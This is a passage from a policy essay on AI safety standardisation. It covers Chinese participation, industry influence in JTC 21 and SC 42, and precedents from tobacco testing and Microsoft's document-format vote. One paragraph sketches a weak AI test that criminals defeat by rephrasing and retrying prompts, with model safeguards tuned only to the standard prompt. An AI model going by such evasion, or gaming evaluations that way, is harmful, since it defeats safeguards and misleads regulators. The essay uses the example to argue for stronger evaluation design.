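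The time saved on a frontier standard might be disappointing too. If the institutes started in January 2027 and took 20 months again, they would finish in September 2028. A fast-track vote, including time to deal with comments, could take another year, so the standard would appear in late 2029, perhaps nine months earlier than through the ordinary procedure. The better argument for the staged route is that developers and auditors could use the institutes' version from 2028, and the countries voting on it would have seen how it worked.

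### If China rejects the text

China could not block a fast-track standard alone. If all 49 P-members voted, 17 would have to vote against the text to deny it a two-thirds majority. Other countries that resented being left out of the drafting might supply those votes, especially since many members of SC 42 have no safety institute in the network.

A dispute over wireless networks shows what could happen if China lost a vote on an AI standard. In 2003 China announced that wireless devices sold there would have to use its own security standard, WAPI. It suspended the requirement under American pressure and proposed WAPI to ISO and the IEC. In 2006 their members rejected WAPI and approved an alternative from the IEEE, an engineering association based in the United States. China appealed unsuccessfully, but by 2009 it was requiring mobile phones with Wi-Fi to support WAPI.

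Phone makers coped with two standards because a phone can support both, and a developer could likewise run both an American and a Chinese safety test at a tolerable extra cost. The greater danger is that China would accept no standard on biological or cyber risks, or would write a weaker one. Chinese companies publish models that people in other countries can download and run, so if Chinese developers ignored a standard, people anywhere could still get a dangerous model.

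China might reject a text for reasons unrelated to safety. It has less to lose from a common test for biological weapons than from the precedent of Americans and their allies writing the rules for AI. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation based in Shanghai, which could become a rival venue for writing them.

Letting Chinese experts in early would therefore be worth some delay, at least on subjects where both governments want the same thing. Fort suggests starting with incident response plans, and the talks between Bessent and He support that choice. SC 42 could also open its preliminary item on AI safety to Chinese drafters now, while the institutes develop test methods to submit later. Thresholds would be the worst subject to present to China in a finished document, because China would have had no part in choosing the numbers and would face a vote on them within months.

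The opposite risk is that China, or any other participant, joins the drafting to slow it down. The institutes can limit this by publishing their own guidance first and revising it whatever happens at ISO. Meanwhile, American companies are due to have their rules on internal controls by the end of January 2027. If nobody else has written anything by then, auditors abroad may well start from the American text, and SC 42 would later have to persuade them to switch.

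## Industry influence in standards committees

Frontier developers will help write almost any standard for testing frontier models, because committees need people who know how to run the tests and developers employ many of them. But a company can use its seat on the committee to weaken a requirement that would cost it money, and readers of the finished standard will rarely be able to tell.

### How a company shapes a text

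Drafting a standard takes years of meetings, and experts or their employers usually cover the costs themselves, so few people can keep taking part. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks business lobbying in Brussels, interviewed more than ten people active in European AI standardisation for its report *Bias baked in*. In the report, an officer on one national AI committee estimates that about 20 people follow the work and at most five write the standards. A company that pays for one full-time expert can therefore have a lot of influence on a text without breaking any rule.

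The best position for a company's expert is editor. Editors write down what the group has agreed, but they choose the wording, and anyone who dislikes it has to persuade the group to change it. A draft often begins with a call for contributions, and a company that already has an internal policy can submit it. If the group builds on that policy, the company will comply from the first day and its rivals will have to adapt. JTC 21's public list of projects named editors for seven documents that came from ISO and the IEC, and six of the seven editors represented companies.

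A multinational can also join the national standards body of every country where it has a branch. One interviewee remembers a meeting where people from seven countries made much the same point, and then realising that they all had the same line manager. Where a company has no branch, it can pay a consultant, who has to tell the meeting their name and country but not who their client is. Even a committee chair's nationality can be a poor guide to their interests. The chair of SC 42 comes from the United States but was a vice president in Huawei's research arm in early 2025, according to Corporate Europe Observatory.

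Companies that can't get their own wording accepted can still delay wording they oppose. A committee's leaders may override a sustained objection, but they would usually rather settle it when a deadline is approaching. One easy way to do so is to change "shall", which marks a requirement in an ISO text, to "should", which marks a recommendation.

A company can also weaken a requirement while keeping the word "shall". Suppose a draft reads, "The developer shall not release a model that scores above 1.5 times the control group without additional safeguards." The company proposes instead, "The developer shall define, document and regularly review a threshold for additional safeguards." The new sentence is still mandatory and sounds responsible, but no model can fail it. Committees also choose this kind of wording for good reasons, such as uncertainty about the right number, so the wording alone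 doesn't prove that anyone lobbied for it.

### The people in JTC 21

In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory reported identifying 143 participants in JTC 21, the committee writing Europe's AI standards.

| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

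Companies and consultancies together made up 55%. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms. Nearly a quarter, about 13 people, worked for American firms, which is roughly as many as all of civil society sent. Microsoft and IBM employed four each.

JTC 21 does not publish a list of its members, so the researchers searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee. They added others named in colleagues' posts and a few from conference pages. This was a reasonable method, but the researchers couldn't confirm every membership. The Commission put the number of experts at more than 200, so the count missed over a quarter of them. Who reports their membership online may also be biased, since consultants look for clients on LinkedIn and civil servants mostly don't, though the researchers saw no reason to expect a bias. A headcount also gives the same weight to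 an expert who drafts every week and one who never attends.

The European Commission accepted in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that industry had a majority, and called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. The Commission added that civil society had sent clearly more experts than for other safety laws.

A year later, the European Commission cited different figures. In a March 2025 questionnaire run by the committee's own task group on inclusiveness, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. The Commission did not report how many people had answered, and the results are on a platform that only participants can use.

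The two sets of figures may conflict less than they seem to. If the questionnaire let consultants describe themselves as independents, the campaigners' own data would put company representatives at 38% and everyone else at 62%. Who pays the consultants would then matter most, but neither source shows this.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The group wanted the Commission to publish meeting minutes and the names of the experts' employers and the consultants' clients, and to require a better balance of interests. The Commission already applies similar rules to the expert groups that advise it.

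The European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry that September. The Commission had told the campaigners that it was not responsible for what CEN and CENELEC produced or how they produced it. She wrote in her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability in the adoption*, that this was hard to reconcile with the Court of Justice's rulings, which require the Commission to monitor the work in detail.

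The Commission replied in February 2026 that it did monitor the work. Seven of its officials observed JTC 21, and in February 2025 about a dozen had reviewed every draft. The Commission relies on its own staff to assess AI standards, although for other laws it has used outside consultants, including EY, which has its own people in JTC 21. It refused to release working documents, arguing that drafts and minutes are not yet law and that disclosure would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. It also said it had no list of experts' employers to publish, because the committee's platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

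Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability in the adoption* (2026). She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and that it was working to involve more of civil society. She also suggested how the Commission could encourage more transparency.

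The campaigners lost on the formal point. But the Ombudsman's decision doesn't settle whether companies have too much influence in JTC 21, because she judges the conduct of EU institutions, and CEN and CENELEC are private organisations.

### A test that suited the cigarette

ISO's tobacco committee, TC 126, provides the most worrying precedent for AI evaluation. In 1936, chemists at the American Tobacco Company described a smoking machine that took a two-second, 35-millilitre puff once a minute. The US Federal Trade Commission chose the same settings when it began official tests of tar and nicotine in 1967, and ISO later put them into an international standard.

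Bialous and Yach found in a 2001 *Tobacco Control* article that the tobacco industry had largely determined the committee's standards. Much of the preparatory science came from CORESTA, a research association whose members are mainly tobacco companies, and health experts took little part.

The method was precise, and any competent laboratory could repeat it. But manufacturers put tiny ventilation holes in their filters, which let in air that diluted the smoke and lowered the machine's reading. Smokers covered some of the holes with their lips or fingers, and took bigger and more frequent puffs to get the nicotine they wanted. Companies sold the low-scoring cigarettes as "light". In 2001 the US National Cancer Institute found no convincing evidence that these design changes had benefited public health. A federal judge ruled in 2006 that the large American companies had marketed light cigarettes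 as less harmful while knowing how people really smoked them.

The method's defenders correctly point out that its designers meant it for comparing brands and that no single setting can imitate every smoker. Governments nevertheless based legal limits on the readings.

In 2018, ISO published a more intense method for testing cigarettes, in which a machine takes a 55-millilitre puff every 30 seconds with the filter's ventilation holes blocked. The machine draws 110 millilitres a minute, up from 35 under the older method. That year, the Dutch public health institute tested 100 brands with the new method and measured two to 26 times as much tar as with the older one, which EU law still uses.

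An AI test could go wrong in the same way. Developers might agree on a method that leaves the model's refusals on, uses one standard prompt and allows one attempt per task. Every laboratory would get the same low score, but criminals would rephrase the request and try a hundred times. A model with safeguards tuned to the standard prompt would comply with the test, as cigarettes with ventilated filters did, whereas Volkswagen had to break the law to beat its emissions test.

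The European Commission's review might not catch this. Its checklist for harmonised standards requires tests to be reproducible and appropriate. The smoking machine test would easily have met the first requirement, and assessors would have needed to know enough about smokers to reject it under the second. A bad method is also hard to replace once legal limits depend on it, because a better one would make products already on sale illegal.

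### Recruiting votes for a document format

Microsoft's campaign for its document format shows how a company can win a vote. The company had a strong motive because some governments, starting with Massachusetts in 2005, wanted to store their documents in open standard formats, and ISO had already approved a rival format.

In Sweden, more than 20 companies joined the national committee just before it decided its position in August 2007. Most were Microsoft partners, and most voted yes. A Microsoft employee had emailed partners to suggest they join and offered marketing support in return. Microsoft admitted this and called the email a mistake. The Swedish standards body annulled the result because one company had voted twice, and Sweden abstained.

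Similarly, eleven countries became P-members of the joint ISO and IEC committee for information technology in the run-up to the international vote, and most then supported the format. It still failed because only 17 of the 32 P-members that voted yes or no were in favour, well short of the required two-thirds, and 26% of the yes and no votes from all members were negative, just over the limit.

National bodies had sent thousands of comments. Ecma, which had submitted the format, proposed about 1,000 responses, and delegates had five days in Geneva in February 2008 to deal with them. They settled most in a single bulk vote, without discussion. The format then passed, with 24 of 32 P-members in favour and 14% of all votes against. Norway changed its vote to yes although most of its technical committee objected, and 13 of the committee's 23 members later resigned in protest.

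IBM, which backed the rival format, lobbied hard against Microsoft's. The objections improved the text of the standard but had less effect on Microsoft's product. The final standard has a strict version and a transitional one for old documents, but Microsoft's next edition of Office could save only in the transitional version.

A developer could use the same approach to get its own evaluation suite approved. Suppose SC 42's 49 P-members vote 30 to 19 in favor of the draft, which fails with 61% support. If 11 more countries join the committee and vote yes, support rises to 68%. The draft would then need 16 more yes votes from countries outside the committee to bring the negative share down to a quarter. Persuading that many countries would be hard, but a company with customers in 100 countries could try. If the draft passed, trade law would put pressure on governments to use that company's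 test.

### Who wins in private rule-making

In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), a book about private bodies that write rules for world markets, Büthe and Mattli argue that money and technical skill are necessary but not sufficient for winning in standard-setting. In ISO and the IEC, the winners also hear about a project early and speak through a well-organised national body.

This favoured Europeans. A typical European country has one national body at the top of a hierarchy, which passes news down to companies and brings their views together. The United States has hundreds of competing standards organisations, so American companies often heard about international projects late and had no common position. Büthe and Mattli's surveys of companies on both sides of the Atlantic support this account. Büthe and Mattli also stress that common standards produce losers as well as winners, since companies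 whose existing practice differs from the standard have to pay to change.

The largest AI companies have partly overcome the American disadvantage by joining European national bodies through their branches, which lets them get early warning of new projects from the Irish or German body when ANSI doesn't provide it. If Büthe and Mattli are right, smaller American developers and countries with weak national bodies will lose most, and more seats on the international committee won't help them much unless they also hear about projects in time.

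### Has industry changed the AI standards?

The figures on JTC 21 show only that companies take part. Corporate Europe Observatory also reports that Microsoft employees have regularly headed at least three national delegations, though a head of delegation has to follow the position agreed at home. Showing that companies changed the content would require tracing a requirement in an early draft, a company's objection to it, and weaker text in the final version. Bialous and Yach had access to the tobacco industry's internal documents, but nobody has published anything comparable for AI standards.

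An expert who sits on both SC 42 and JTC 21 told the campaigners that lobbying by technology companies had often limited ISO/IEC texts to recommendations. The expert is well placed to know, but is anonymous and doesn't say which clauses changed.

The same expert criticised the ISO/IEC texts' definition of risk, which could have let companies weigh people's rights against profit. The definition suits companies, but ISO adopted it for risk management in general in 2009, long before SC 42 existed, so AI companies inherited it.

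In the best-documented attempt at industry influence, large technology companies pushed for Europe to reuse ISO/IEC 42001 instead of writing its own quality management standard. A Microsoft employee who had edited ISO/IEC 42001 in SC 42 was also the editor for the subject in JTC 21. The attempt failed, but the dispute caused a delay of more than a year. Some interviewees suspected that companies welcomed the delay because they preferred to keep the work at ISO.

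There is even less evidence of industry influence on standards for frontier evaluations, because no committee has yet drafted a threshold that a company could weaken. The closest case is the plan to leave fixed quantities out of ISO/IEC 42119-8. Developers would probably like that choice, but a neutral engineer might make it too. Without the comments and minutes, outsiders can't tell whether industry influenced the plan.

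There is good evidence that many companies take part in standards committees, some evidence that they have tried to influence the standards, and very little that they have weakened a particular safety requirement. The committees' secrecy partly explains why the last kind of evidence is scarce, but campaigners shouldn't treat its scarcity as proof that companies have weakened requirements.

### Expertise, rivalry and the Code of Practice

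Developers can make a strong case that a committee without them would write worse tests. They have run more evaluations on frontier models than anyone else and know which evaluations are unreliable. An uplift trial designed by people who had never coached a volunteer could easily produce a falsely low score. The cigarette case doesn't refute this. Tobacco chemists knew a great deal about smoke, and the mistake was having hardly any doctors present when the chemists decided what the machine should imitate.

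Another reply is that rivals scrutinize one another's proposals. IBM had the staff and the motive to go through Microsoft's huge specification, which no charity could have done. Competing AI developers would likewise object if one of them proposed a test that favored its own model.

Rivalry is a much weaker safeguard when a committee decides how strict a rule should be. Tobacco companies competed fiercely for customers, yet they all gained from a testing machine that gave low readings. Similarly, frontier developers would all save money if a threshold were lenient or absent. A company with unusually good safeguards might want a strict rule that its rivals would struggle to meet, but a committee can't count on having such a member. Regulators should therefore be wary of a rule that all the developers readily support.

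Companies also lobby outside standards bodies, so taking the work away from those bodies wouldn't end corporate influence. Companies lobbied on the AI Act and then on the Code of Practice. Independent experts chaired the drafting of the Code, and almost 1,000 organisations and individuals asked to take part. But the developers had separate workshops with the chairs, without the other participants, and Corporate Europe Observatory complained about this.

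The Code did become less demanding in some places. Early drafts required every signatory to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination. The third draft, in March 2025, made this assessment optional, and the final Code doesn't include discrimination among its four named risks. Companies had pressed for a narrower Code, but some safety researchers also wanted it to concentrate on catastrophic risks, so the change doesn't prove that lobbying worked. Developers didn't get everything they asked for, and Meta refused to sign the final text, which it said went beyond the AI Act.

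Outsiders can at least have this argument about the Code, because the Commission published each draft and anyone could compare them. Lobbying may influence laws and codes as easily as standards, but it is easier to see in laws and codes.

### What could limit the influence

The EU already funds public-interest representation in standardisation. According to the European Commission, it gives an average of €1.37 million a year to ANEC, which represents consumers, and €366,000 to the trade unions' confederation, ETUC. These sums cover every subject from toys to lifts. The funding does bring some influence. ANEC has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups, and the EU-funded Small Business Standards (SBS) leads the group drafting the standards on risk and quality management.

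But none of these organisations can vote, and they have no automatic place in SC 42, where much of the text originates. One non-profit expert waited nine months for access to JTC 21's documents. In *Inclusive AI governance*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Galvagna (2023) doubted that standards bodies had the expertise or legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights, and suggested a central hub to support civil society groups that take part. For frontier testing, funded seats would be most useful if they went to biologists and security researchers with no ties to a developer.

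Adach notes that the Commission's proposed Standardisation Regulation includes new requirements on transparency and inclusiveness. On 3 December, three organisations representing small firms welcomed the proposal's aims in SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) but asked for stronger representation.

Voting limits would directly address industry's numerical advantage. ANSI's rules for American standards normally cap any single interest group at a third of the seats on a committee that writes safety standards. Companies held 38% of the places in the JTC 21 count, or 55% with consultancies. But countries cast the votes on ISO and CEN standards, so the limit would have to apply in each national mirror committee. Two of the 89 members of the British committee came from civil society. Since 2023, EU law has reserved the main decisions on standards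 requested by the European Commission for national bodies from the European Economic Area. This prevents companies from voting on those decisions directly but doesn't restrict companies that have joined the national bodies.

Disclosure is easier and would probably achieve more. A register of employers and clients would have exposed the seven colleagues who shared a manager. Publishing the written comments on each draft, along with each commenter's employer, would be better still because it would show whether companies were changing the content. A committee could still keep its discussions closed, which would address the usual objection that experts speak more freely in private. It would also have to remove sensitive details from comments on dangerous-capability tests.

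Yeung and Shaw argue that where a standard involves politically contested choices, the Commission should take over from the committees and issue common specifications. The Commission, unlike JTC 21, answers to Parliament. At a hearing of the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, the deputy director of the European Disability Forum similarly argued that an accountable public body should write the standards that support EU law, and cited the US Access Board as a model (EESC (2026)).

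Common specifications would work well for thresholds, since the Commission could set the figure while a committee wrote the test. They would work less well for methods, because the Commission would have to get much of the expertise from the same companies. They also have no established route to other countries. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to use them for the AI Act, although it might reconsider if CEN and CENELEC delivered inadequate standards.

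For methods, the most promising remedy is to let government institutes write the first draft. Whoever writes it has an advantage, and at present that is usually a company that already has a policy. Institute staff have tested frontier models and don't sell them. But they depend on developers for access, and many have worked for one or may hope to, so they should also publish their drafts and any comments from companies. A committee could still weaken the draft, but everyone could see what it had removed.
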